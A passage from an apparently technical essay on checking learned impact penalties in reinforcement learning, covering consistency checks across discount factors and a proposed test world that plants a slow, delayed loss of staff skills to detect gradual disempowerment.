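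A designer can also train separate value functions with different discount factors (γ). If rewards are never negative, attainable value can't fall as γ rises, so if the estimates are 30 at γ = 0.97 and 25 at γ = 0.996, at least one of them is wrong. This check needs no simulator or extra data.

Passing both tests shows only that the estimates are consistent with each other. If a loss occurs 2,000 steps after an action and no record extends that far, estimates for every shorter window can agree and still all be wrong. Abraham and colleagues used comparisons over many steps to correct values during training, but nobody seems to have used them to check an impact penalty.

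### Planting a slow drift

None of these checks directly tests for gradual disempowerment. To test for it, a designer could build a world with a slow loss whose size and timing are known. Suppose an agent can hand a building's repairs to a machine. Nothing visible changes that day, but the staff slowly forget how to do repairs, and after $k$ steps they can no longer reopen a jammed door. A second machine looks the same but leaves the staff's skills intact. The estimate passes the test if the penalty for the first machine is reliably higher.

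The designer would need to vary the delay, the size of the loss, and whether the state includes the staff's skills. Some delays would need to be longer than any in the training data. The size of the loss should vary because Chen's results suggest that a check can catch large failures and still miss smaller ones that matter. If the state leaves out the staff's skills, the network receives the same input for both machines and can't pass.

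Checking the estimate also requires calculating the exact penalty, because discounting alone can hide a loss long after the effective horizon. A network that misses such a loss may have learned its values perfectly, in which case the remedy would be a longer horizon rather than better training.

Nobody seems to have run such a test on a learned impact measure. The closest existing worlds are the SafeLife levels with patterns that either recover or never do. Turner and colleagues left these levels to future work, and the damage in them starts at once. Passing the test would show that the method can detect the kind of slow loss that was planted when the state records its cause. Real institutions could also lose capacities that nobody thought to record, and the test would not show whether the method can detect those losses.
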